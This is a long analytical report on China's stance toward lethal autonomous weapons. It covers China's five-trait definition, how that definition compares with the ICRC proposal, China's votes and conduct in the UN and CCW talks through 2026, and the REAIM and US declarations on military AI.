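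The fifth trait, evolution, is the hardest to test. It applies to a device that learns on its own from its surroundings and expands its functions "in a degree exceeding human expectations". Most AI systems learn before they are used and then stay fixed until the developer updates them, but a weapon with this trait would keep learning in the field. China did not say whose expectations count, so an engineer who designed a drone to find new ways around air defences could argue that it had not exceeded hers when it found one. China acknowledged part of the problem by inviting more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution.

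Other governments shared some of these concerns. According to the chair's summary of the April 2018 talks, published by the United Nations, delegations discussed whether a self-learning machine might redefine its own targets, and whether the description should include a "stop button". China combined such characteristics into one test.

### What makes a weapon acceptable

China says acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" but "are always under human control". China says this means people must be able to use the weapon in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time. The weapon must also comply in operation with the basic humanitarian law principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

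The second condition is a little stricter than in 2021, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote only that states must make efforts to ensure that humans could suspend a weapon at any time. But none of the conditions requires a person to approve each strike. Mako likewise reads China's position as closer to supervision "on the loop", where a person watches and can step in, than to approval of every targeting decision. He also says China is committed to "Meaningful Human Control". This is misleading as a description of its papers, because China rejected that phrase in 2016 and referred only to human control in 2021 and 2022.

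Under China's proposal, each country would choose its own specific measures for regulating acceptable weapons. China recommended training, risk reduction and human involvement throughout a weapon's life, with stricter measures for some categories than for others. It also proposed that countries share practices and case studies, but it did not propose inspections. The ban on unacceptable weapons is therefore the only part of the proposal that would clearly create a new international legal duty.

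### Thirteen combinations in between

In paragraph 10 of the working paper, China asked states to sort autonomous weapons into two classes, unacceptable and acceptable. But a weapon can fit neither definition if it has too few traits to be unacceptable and still fails the conditions for being acceptable.

A lethal weapon can have or lack each of the other four traits, which gives 16 combinations. Paragraph 12 puts one of them, the weapon with all four, among those to ban. An acceptable weapon must be under human control, stoppable and discriminating, so it must lack the first three traits, but it might or might not learn. At most two combinations are therefore acceptable, and at least 13 belong to neither class.

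| Traits besides lethality | Without self-learning | With self-learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Acceptable if it meets the conditions | Acceptable at most |
| No human control | Neither: unsupervised anti-tank munition with a self-destruct timer | Neither: speculative |
| Cannot be stopped | Neither: implausible | Neither: implausible |
| Indiscriminate | Neither: supervised sentry gun that fires at anything moving | Neither: speculative |
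| No human control, cannot be stopped | Neither: the same anti-tank munition without a timer | Neither: speculative |
| No human control, indiscriminate | Neither: landmine that disarms itself after a month | Neither: speculative |
| Cannot be stopped, indiscriminate | Neither: implausible | Neither: implausible |
| No human control, cannot be stopped, indiscriminate | Neither: landmine that stays live | Unacceptable |

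China would accept at most two of the combinations, and it might accept fewer for two reasons. First, a weapon that learns beyond anyone's expectations is hardly "reliable and manageable", so China might refuse to accept it even under supervision. Second, a weapon can lack a trait without meeting the matching condition. A weapon lacks the autonomy trait if a person controls it for part of the task, but the condition requires control at all times. Likewise, a drone that looks for tanks lacks the trait of indiscriminate killing, even if it cannot judge whether destroying a particular tank would kill too many civilians.

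Four of the 13 are implausible in practice because a person would have some control over the weapon during its task, yet nobody could stop it. An operator who can redirect a munition in flight can normally stop the attack by steering it into an empty field. The nearest real examples are ordinary missiles that a soldier aims and cannot recall, but few governments would call these autonomous because the soldier has chosen the target.

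Another four depend on a weapon that keeps learning in the field. An engineer might build one, but armies have a strong reason not to want it, because they test weapons before issuing them and the results would soon be out of date.

That leaves five combinations that need no new technology. A landmine that stays live comes closest to the ban. It can kill, nobody controls it or can switch it off from a distance, and it does not distinguish a soldier from a child. It falls outside the ban only because it does not learn. China would reply that a mine is an automatic weapon, which it wants states to distinguish from an autonomous one, and that the CCW already has a protocol on mines. Both points are fair, but neither addresses a newer device that behaves the same way and has no protocol of its own.

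The two definitions cover at most three of the 16 cases, and some of the cases they miss are realistic. This count of combinations doesn't measure how many actual weapons fall into each class, and most of the weapons that armies want may well belong to the first row of the table.

States could treat the weapons that fall in neither category in two ways. They could accept every weapon that is not unacceptable, which would make the conditions in paragraph 13 aspirations. Or they could accept only weapons that meet those conditions, which would also rule out the unassigned weapons and so restrict far more than the ban does. China's demand that acceptable weapons are "always under human control" favours the second reading, but its warning against general prohibitions favours the first.

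### Three weapons

A hypothetical loitering munition searches for radar vehicles. An operator watches its video and can call off an attack through an abort link, but does not have to approve one. The munition is lethal but has none of the other four traits, because a person supervises it, can stop it, and has given it a specific kind of target, and its software does not change. It is acceptable under China's test if its users also comply with humanitarian law.

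An operator may not be able to stop the munition in time even if the abort link works perfectly. If the munition dives at 60 metres per second from 600 metres away, the operator has ten seconds to notice a mistake and send the command, which may be enough. If the same operator supervises twelve munitions and they all dive together, there is less than one second for each. China's condition that humans can suspend a weapon "at any time" doesn't set a minimum time for the operator to act or limit how many weapons one person may supervise.

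Now suppose the enemy jams the link halfway through the flight and the munition carries on searching. Nobody can stop it any more, so it may have the third trait, although the operation could be terminated when it started. The second trait is also doubtful. A person controlled the munition for the first half of the flight, so human control was not absent "during the entire process" unless the task means only the final attack. The munition still looks for radar vehicles and still does not learn, so it lacks the last two traits. It has at most three of the five, and the ban does not cover it.

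The munition is no longer acceptable either, because it is not always under human control. It has moved from the acceptable class into the gap between the two classes, although its design has not changed. This is a practical defect, since jamming is common in war and an army must decide which weapons to buy long before it knows which links will fail. A rule requiring a munition to land or destroy itself when it loses contact could solve the problem. China's conditions seem to point towards such a rule, but the working paper does not include one.

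The third weapon is a group of armed drones that someone sends into a district to attack every person they detect. No one supervises them or can recall them, and they teach themselves new tactics in ways their makers did not foresee. China would ban them because they have all five traits, though their owner could argue that drones confined to one district do not kill "regardless of conditions".

If the maker adds a working off switch, the drones lose the third trait and the ban in paragraph 12 no longer covers them, even if no one ever uses the switch. They would still kill everyone in the district, an attack that humanitarian law already prohibits whether or not the drones have an off switch.

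Indiscriminate killing is one of the five traits in China's test, so the ban would apply only to weapons whose normal use is already illegal. Canada raised a related point about a proposal by seven European countries in July 2022. According to Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, Canada said that states had an obligation, not merely a commitment, to avoid weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. A new protocol could still be useful because it would name the banned weapons, making violations harder to excuse. If it covered development, it would also bar states from building them.

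### China's case for a narrow ban

China mainly argues that autonomy is not harmful in itself. It divided an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and argued that a weapon can handle some of these stages by itself without causing indiscriminate harm. A general ban could therefore "undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries". For example, a ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. If a human had to approve each shot, the delay could let the missile sink the ship, and the rule would not protect any civilians.

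China also argued that the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The software that lets a drone recognise a vehicle can help a farmer or a rescue team as well as a gunner. China concluded from this that the more technologies states discuss, the more objections they will have and the less likely they are to agree on anything. This argument has some force because the CCW works by consensus.

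The protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent for a narrow ban adopted in advance. States banned lasers designed to blind people permanently without first settling the future of all military lasers, and armies can still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. But the comparison is imperfect, because the protocol depends mainly on whether the maker designed the weapon to blind, while the five-trait test would require a state to establish five things about a weapon. Two of those depend on definitions that China itself considered unfinished.

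Chinese officials apparently do not think the test is narrow. Chinese delegates interviewed for a study quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* expected weapons without any human oversight to exist soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If they are right, a ban on these weapons would be timely, even though the weapons sound like science fiction. The study nevertheless concluded that the definition sets "an extremely high threshold".

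China has also gone further than several other powers in being willing to put a prohibition into a treaty, although it later attached conditions about timing. Wareham records that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiations on new law in April 2018. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) describes a 2022 proposal by the United States and five partners for a document of existing legal requirements and non-binding principles.

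### Would it ban anything?

Critics reply that this willingness requires China to give up almost nothing. Mako calls the line "remarkably narrow" and China's stance "undeniably comfortable", because the ban applies only to weapons with all five traits. He argues that many weapons outside the ban could still fail to tell civilians from combatants or to assess proportionality, especially in crowded and changing surroundings. Blame would also be hard to assign, since a commander could point to the machine's autonomy and the manufacturer could point to the commander's supervision.

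Kania made much the same criticism when the traits first appeared. She pointed out that a weapon with a shutdown fail-safe, or even limited human involvement, would fall outside the definition. She worried more that a ban on the extreme cases could implicitly legitimise everything else. She also found a much broader definition in a 2011 Chinese military dictionary, which describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The loitering munition in the first example would easily meet that definition. The difference shows that Chinese officers had a broader concept available, but it does not prove bad faith, because the dictionary was not written for treaty negotiations.

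*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) also contrasts China's repeated support for a legal ban with its narrow understanding of which weapons the ban would cover.

The critics are largely right about the ban itself. It is hard to think of a commander who would want a weapon with all five traits, because it could attack the commander's own troops and nobody could stop it. Kania herself doubts that the Chinese military would release such weapons, given its attachment to centralised command. China would therefore give up very little by banning them. The criticism is weaker when applied to the whole working paper, because China also set conditions for the weapons it would allow. If those conditions were binding, the jammed munition would violate them, but China left enforcement to each government.

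In paragraph 11, China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five, so states could add others. The effect of an addition depends on how the characteristics combine, but China's defenders can point to the wording as an apparent concession to those who want a wider ban.

Adding a sixth trait would widen the ban if any one trait were enough to make a weapon unacceptable, but would narrow it further if a weapon must have all of them, because the weapon would have to meet one more condition. A lethal weapon could then have any of 32 combinations of the other five traits, and states would have agreed to prohibit only one.

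Acheson reports that in July 2022 China insisted to the expert group that the five features "cannot be singled out and must be taken together". Canada had objected that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons, but China therefore saw no problem in including lethality. This makes it difficult to read the open list as an offer to ban weapons with only some of the features.

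The paper can also be read more generously. China wrote in paragraph 12 that weapons with all five characteristics "clearly" pose significant humanitarian risks, which leaves open whether other weapons do too. States could therefore agree on a second group of unacceptable weapons, with different characteristics, without contradicting the paper, though China has not said what it would include. Single English words are weak evidence for this reading, because the version that China (2022) circulated in July is labelled "Unofficial Translation".

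### The Red Cross alternative

The ICRC recommended a different two-part ban in 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any that target human beings. For all others, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and on the situations in which armies may use them. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to step in and switch them off.

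Either ground is enough for a ban under this proposal, whereas China would ban only weapons that have all five traits.

| Hypothetical weapon | China's test | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that looks for radar vehicles, with an abort link | Acceptable if it complies with humanitarian law | Allowed within limits |
| The same munition after jamming | Neither class | Not banned if still predictable, but lacks the required supervision |
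| Munition that looks for soldiers, with an abort link | Acceptable if it complies with humanitarian law | Banned |
| Learning drones that attack anyone, with no off switch | Unacceptable | Banned on both grounds |
| The same drones with an off switch | Neither class | Banned on both grounds |

China and the ICRC disagree most about the munition that searches for soldiers. Soldiers are lawful targets, and China would accept the weapon if a person could suspend it and its users obeyed the law. The ICRC would not accept it, because a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and a sensor may not detect the difference. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine's calculation determine whether a person dies.

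The ICRC proposal has difficulties too. "Predictable" is a matter of degree, like "exceeding human expectations", so states would have to agree on how much uncertainty is too much. The distinction between people and objects is also harder to draw than it looks, since a munition that destroys a tank usually kills the crew. A ban on weapons that target people would cover an automatic gun guarding a military base, which many governments would call defensive. China's objection to general prohibitions would apply fully to such a ban.

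Some other proposals are closer to China's. According to Acheson's account of their paper, the seven European countries would outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Their ban does not require a weapon to be indiscriminate or to learn, so its wording covers more weapons than China's. But almost every weapon in an organised army has a chain of command, so a government could argue that its own weapons were exempt.

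In its 2022 paper, China asked the expert group to distinguish "anti-equipment autonomous weapons and anti-personnel autonomous weapons". Half of the ICRC proposal rests on this distinction, though China did not make it part of its own test. China's 2016 paper supports the ICRC's position more strongly. It described autonomous weapons as "incapable of proportionate decisions", and such a weapon would be hard to use lawfully wherever civilians might be present. By 2022, China no longer said this of all autonomous weapons and was asking states to accept those that could meet the legal standard.

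## China's votes and conduct in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

China says it would accept a treaty banning a narrow class of autonomous weapons, so its conduct when other governments try to start negotiations is a useful check on that offer. China has abstained in New York, where no single state can stop a resolution. In Geneva, where any state can block a decision, it allowed the two most important decisions of 2026, the expert group's final report in September and a new mandate for the group in November.

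### The votes in New York

UN members have voted on a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | Abstained both times |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | Not among the three against |
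| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Abstained in the committee |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | No vote by 21 November | Abstained in the committee |

The resolutions have become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly only asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. In 2025 it called on the parties to the CCW to finish their elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations.

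On 29 October 2026 the First Committee called outright for negotiations. China abstained, as did Iran and Saudi Arabia, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Only the committee had voted when The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the vote to the General Assembly.

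China abstained in the committee in both 2023 and 2026, while some other states changed their votes. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but opposed those of 2025 and 2026. Israel and North Korea, which had also abstained in 2023, later voted against.

The vote alone doesn't show why China abstained. China might object to the General Assembly as the forum, since it has long said that states should discuss these weapons under the CCW. But the 2025 resolution left the work with the CCW's parties and only urged them on, so a preference for the CCW can't fully explain the abstention unless China objects to the Assembly giving the CCW any instructions.

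The best guide to China's thinking is a speech its delegation gave in the First Committee shortly before the 2025 vote. The delegation was speaking in a general debate on conventional weapons and did not mention the draft resolution, so the speech was not an explanation of vote.

### "When the conditions are mature"

In that speech, which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first "seek consensus on the relevant working characterisations and the scope of the regulation". It also asked countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons, a request that doesn't depend on a treaty.

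A working characterisation describes what negotiators are discussing and need not be as exact as a legal definition. The scope of the rules is a separate matter, because states could agree, for example, that a warship's automatic missile defence is an autonomous weapon and still exempt it from any restrictions.

China treats agreement on these two points as necessary before negotiations begin, but it did not say that agreement would be enough. It might have other conditions. For example, it may not want to bind itself while the United States stays free to build whatever it likes. Governments often make that sort of demand in arms control, and it would be reasonable, but China has not included it in the formula.

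China also did not specify what would count as agreement among states, such as how many would have to agree or by when. Because the CCW works by consensus, China can withhold its own agreement on a characterisation and then accurately say that there is none. Every other party can do the same. A promise to negotiate once states agree is therefore a weaker commitment in the CCW than it would be in a body that votes.

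The Chinese original of the speech sets a firmer condition than the English version. In the Chinese, China wanted the parties to reach agreement on definition and scope first, whereas the English requires states only to "seek" consensus. A diplomat who relied on the English could argue that the expert group had met the condition simply by trying to agree, but the Chinese wording would not support that argument.

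China does not appear to have said what else would make the conditions mature. These two prerequisites are the closest it has come to an explanation. Its demand for a definition goes back to its 2016 paper.

### Three years of drafting in Geneva

The Group of Governmental Experts was trying to write an agreed characterisation while China was asking for one. Its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024. This was a draft of the elements of an instrument, and he revised it as the talks went on. States held 30 days of formal meetings on the subject over three years, as well as many informal ones.

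In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to negotiate from, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Varella (2026) writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the number of countries taking this position passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined them.

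China's own requests were more cautious. In its November 2025 working paper, China asked the group to keep discussing the issues under its existing mandate and make substantive progress as early as possible. It insisted on consensus in the convention's work. It also hoped that the 2026 review conference would examine how well states were implementing the whole convention, and whether it still suited present circumstances, before deciding what to do next.

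Bruun and colleagues reported that China insisted on the word "lethal" in the rolling text during the 2025 sessions. This is China's clearest demand on record from those sessions about the text's content, and it fits the first trait in China's own test.

Less public information is available for 2026. Varella's account of the March session describes interventions by Belgium, Pakistan and the United States but does not mention China. The main dispute she reports was over human control. The American delegation would not accept the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations thought too weak.

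On that issue, China's declared position was closer to the majority's. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs had told the First Committee in October 2024 that relevant weapon systems "should remain under human control". But the agreement may be shallow, because China takes control to mean that a person can suspend the weapon, whereas some of the states defending the phrase in Geneva want people to be much more involved in each attack.

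The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that when in den Bosch opened the last session on 31 August, he thanked six countries, including China, for paying for ten delegates to attend, and said he hoped the delegates would consider joining the convention. China's willingness to help fund possible new members is a small piece of evidence that it doesn't want the CCW to decline, but it doesn't show what rules China wants the CCW to produce.

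By then, delegates were worried about losing the text. At the end of the March session, according to another United Nations transcript, a Pakistani diplomat had recalled that exhausted delegations in the group's 2023 negotiations deleted nearly everything of substance while working after one in the morning. Belgium warned against "deleting through consensus spree". To try to prevent a repeat, the chair circulated a new draft in June, a draft report in July and a set of compromise suggestions in August, with informal consultations in between.

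The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The campaign Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of wanting to weaken the text, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. Neither Austria nor the campaign named China, and it is unknown whether China asked for any of the deletions.

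### Did China accept a wider ban?

In den Bosch presented the report to the review conference's preparatory committee a few days later. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the agreed elements characterise lethal autonomous weapons and affirm that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations. The elements also require "control and human judgment", and call for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and keep people accountable. Users must be able to understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect from it.

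He linked the prohibitions to existing humanitarian law, a very different basis from China's five-trait test. That law already prohibits every weapon China would ban, but it also prohibits some that China's ban would not cover. The ban would not cover a supervised sentry gun that fires at anything moving, or the self-teaching drones with an off switch, yet both are illegal under humanitarian law if their normal use is to kill whoever is present.

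A jammed munition that goes on searching for radar vehicles is a harder case. It may still distinguish its targets well enough to be lawful, in which case neither approach prohibits it outright. It would then have to meet the requirement for control and human judgement, which it does if programming the target type and search area in advance counts as control, but not if control means being able to call the munition back. China's own conditions for acceptable weapons suggest that it must be possible to call the munition back, which makes them stricter here than a loose reading of the September text.

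On paper, then, China joined a consensus on prohibitions that cover more weapons than its own proposal does. It gave up very little by doing so, because it was acknowledging a duty it already had. Three years earlier, China had joined the consensus on the CCW experts' 2023 report, which said that states must not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use.

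Accepting the report also would not commit a government to putting any of it into a treaty. The group wrote its elements "without prejudging" what kind of instrument they might go into, and asked the review conference to endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". In den Bosch himself said that the text did not reflect any delegation's preferred outcome.

Russia's conduct is the clearest evidence that consensus on the report did not commit governments to a wider ban. Russia joined the same consensus, then told the preparatory committee that its position "remains unchanged" and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Nobody present seems to have thought that Russia had committed itself to a wider ban.

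China's delegation welcomed the report and praised the chair without adding a disclaimer of that kind. It said that China supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention". This statement is friendlier than Russia's and leaves open the possibility of new rules, which Russia saw no need for, but it is not an acceptance of any particular prohibition.

China had said that states must settle the characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons before they could negotiate. The consensus, which the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said 128 states had reached, provided one. China can no longer easily argue that nobody knows what a lethal autonomous weapon is. It has a better argument about scope, because the states that agreed to restate existing law had not agreed on which weapons any additional rules should cover.

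China told the preparatory committee that it expected the review conference to reach, "through consensus-based negotiations", a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. These negotiations are about the mandate, not a treaty, so the statement is a smaller concession than it may seem at first. China did not repeat that the conditions were immature or say that they had ripened.

Other delegations were more specific than China. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more deliberation would solve nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China's wording was compatible with either outcome, provided that everyone agreed to it. Seven weeks later, China abstained on the First Committee's call for negotiations, as it had the year before.

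### The review conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what the expert group should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Around the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States wanted non-binding guidelines instead, and would have taken five years to write them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

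The meeting stalled before it reached any of this because Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning, objecting to how observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, would take part. The president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, sent delegations into private consultations, and six hours later he was still looking for a solution.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and will make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. In UN practice, elaborating a convention often means negotiating its text, so supporters of a treaty can claim that treaty-making has begun. Opponents can reply that the parties deliberately avoided the word "negotiate" and made no commitment on the instrument's legal form.

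The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Press accounts of the week barely mention China. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Before the meeting, Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, had listed the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations, and IBTimes UK relayed a report that the United States, Russia and Israel would oppose binding rules. China is on neither list, and it is not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations.

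According to reporters, no other state backed Russia's procedural demand, so China did not, although the two governments often support each other at the UN. Reporters also recorded that the conference adopted the new mandate by consensus, so China must have been willing to let it pass.

The public record of the conference does not otherwise show what China sought. Much of the bargaining took place in private, where a delegation can resist a phrase without journalists hearing of it, so the lack of a record is not evidence that China was either helpful or obstructive. The American and Russian positions are on record, but they are not evidence of China's position.

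The result suited China well enough, because the parties gave the group a mandate that everyone could accept, as China had asked. Leaving the legal form undecided also fits China's position on mature conditions, since it can take part in drafting for two years before it has to say whether the text should be binding. But China did not get the full review of the convention that it had requested in 2025. Nakamitsu said that procedural disagreements had prevented the conference from examining how states were implementing the treaty, according to Anews.

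### Ambiguity or definitions first?

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told reporters that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Kania had used a similar term in 2018. On this reading, China supports a treaty in principle to side with the majority of states, but keeps the conditions vague to avoid having to give up any weapon it wants.

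A more charitable reading is that China sincerely believes states should know what they are banning before they ban it, as it has said for ten years. This demand is understandable. The arguments in Geneva over "lethal" and "identify" show how much can depend on a definition, and a treaty would restrain very little if its parties understood its central term differently.

China has not always insisted on agreeing a definition before negotiating. When it called for a protocol in April 2018, states were far from agreeing on one. China had just published its own definition, so it may have meant that negotiations could start from the Chinese text. If so, its condition was always that states agree on a definition narrow enough for China.

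Autumn 2026 offered a better test of whether the missing characterisation was China's main reason for holding back. If it was, the consensus of 4 September should have made China more willing to support negotiations, but China abstained again on 29 October. This is only weak evidence against the charitable reading. Eight weeks is a short time for a large bureaucracy to revise a position, the scope of any new rules was still in dispute, and China may have preferred to settle the matter in Geneva three weeks later. Opposition to the new mandate there would have been stronger evidence, but China did not oppose it.

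China's demand for definitions is therefore real, but it explains only part of its position. "Ambiguity" fairly describes the resulting position, since nobody outside the Chinese government can say what would make the conditions mature. It is harder to establish whether officials intended this ambiguity, because a foreign ministry that had to satisfy both its diplomats and the armed forces might have arrived at the same vague sentence without intending to be ambiguous.

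The expert group's new task could force a clearer answer from China, because members must now discuss whether the instrument should be legally binding. But the group decides by consensus, and Russia and the United States have already stated their objections. As long as they are prepared to block a binding protocol, China can keep supporting one in principle without showing whether it would sign.

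## Military AI declarations China has signed and declined

While diplomats in Geneva debated autonomous weapons, other groups of governments wrote four non-binding declarations on military AI. China endorsed the first, in February 2023, but not the three that followed. The declarations cover almost any military use of AI, from supply planning to choosing targets.

### The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The governments agreed on a 25-point Call to Action.

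Most of the verbs in REAIM (2023) are mild. Its endorsers "recognise" risks and "invite" states to write national strategies. They come closest to a promise when they say they will "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". They also want human oversight of AI systems, but admit that people have limited time and capacity to provide it. They warn that an army may be at a disadvantage if it adopts AI too late, and may cause harm by accident if it adopts AI without enough research and testing. The text doesn't mention nuclear weapons or require endorsers to report on what they do.

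Counts of the endorsers differ slightly. Hoekstra (2023), then the Dutch foreign minister, said in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* that more than 60 countries had joined. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, a commentary written the following month, gives 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The counts may differ partly because the host listed territories together with countries.

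Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that China signed the statement and recommended working through the UN. Human rights experts complained that the statement did not address AI-guided drones or weapons that kill without human intervention.

### The American declaration, 2023

The United States unveiled its own Political Declaration on the last day of the Hague summit and revised it that November. Two American defence officials, Steene and Jenks (2023), published the revised text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene had helped develop the declaration.

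The declaration sets out ten measures for endorsing states, including reviewing the legality of their military AI, having senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, training the people who use them, and testing every system rigorously throughout its life. Unlike the Hague text, it also includes a promise by states to implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done.

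The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023 and 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). By the endorsers' first meeting in March 2024, there were 54, according to the law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The declaration's list of endorsers includes Libya, Singapore and Türkiye as well as America's closest allies. The South China Morning Post described China as "notably absent".

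Two of the ten measures are close to what China had asked for in its own papers on autonomous weapons, so it seems to have little reason to object to them. Under one, states should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, much as China wants people to be able to suspend a weapon. Under the other, states should monitor self-learning systems to make sure safety features have not degraded. China's fifth trait also concerns machines that learn in the field.

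China might well have objected to the measures' origin. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on unintended bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles, and illustrate the one on senior oversight with a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. By joining the declaration, China would have accepted rules worded largely in the American military's terms and entered a group whose members can refine the measures or add others. It would not have had to admit foreign inspectors, because the declaration calls only for systems that a state's own defence personnel can audit.

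### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Of the 96 countries present, 61 endorsed a Blueprint for Action, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the same number of endorsements. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not.

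The Blueprint published by REAIM (2024) has 20 points and goes beyond the Call to Action in several places. The endorsers wanted "human judgement and control over the use of force", effective procedures for legal review, and further talks on testing. They also called it crucial to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear clause is almost identical to one in a 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, quoted by SIPRI (2025).

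The same paragraph contains the only reference to weapons of mass destruction in the four declarations. The endorsers stressed that AI must not contribute to the spread of such weapons to states or terrorist groups. This is the closest that governments at these summits have come to the scientists' red line from Beijing. China declined to endorse the Blueprint, but a state must endorse all of it or none, so this doesn't show that China rejected the sentence on these weapons.

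Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did not dwell on disagreement when she described China's part in the summit. She said China wanted countries to agree on rules for military AI through dialogue and build an open and just mechanism for governing security, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). China sent a delegation led by Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of department, but did not join the summit's outcome.

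### A Coruña, February 2026

Neither China nor the United States endorsed the Pathways to Action, the declaration from the third summit, in Spain. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed it at the summit, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by the Singaporean research institute RSIS, reported 40 signatories. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including France, the United Kingdom and China's close partner Pakistan.

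This is the most practical of the four texts. REAIM recommended that governments write testing requirements into their doctrine and procurement, review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, and name an official in charge of responsible AI. It also suggested that states share information about their policies, visit each other's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These last steps are voluntary, and several apply only "where consistent with national security".

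Li Chijiang, a deputy director-general of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the ministry's account of what he said. He said countries should "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", comply with humanitarian law and ensure that relevant weapon systems "always remain under human control". They should also manage AI in tiers and support the UN "in playing its due role". He said China would keep building AI into its armed forces, but would not enter an arms race and would "maintain policy transparency". The account does not explain why China did not sign.

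A reporter for the Beijing Daily, Jin Liang, did offer reasons, which Geopolitechs summarises. He argued that principles such as "responsible use" were vague, that the declaration did nothing to offset the lead of countries that had started early, and that China needed "strategic space" for its own research and deployment. A journalist at a party newspaper is unlikely to stray far from the official view, but he was not speaking for the ministry. His first two reasons are weak, because China endorsed the Call to Action, which is vaguer than the Pathways and does no more to offset that lead.

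### What changed after the text China endorsed

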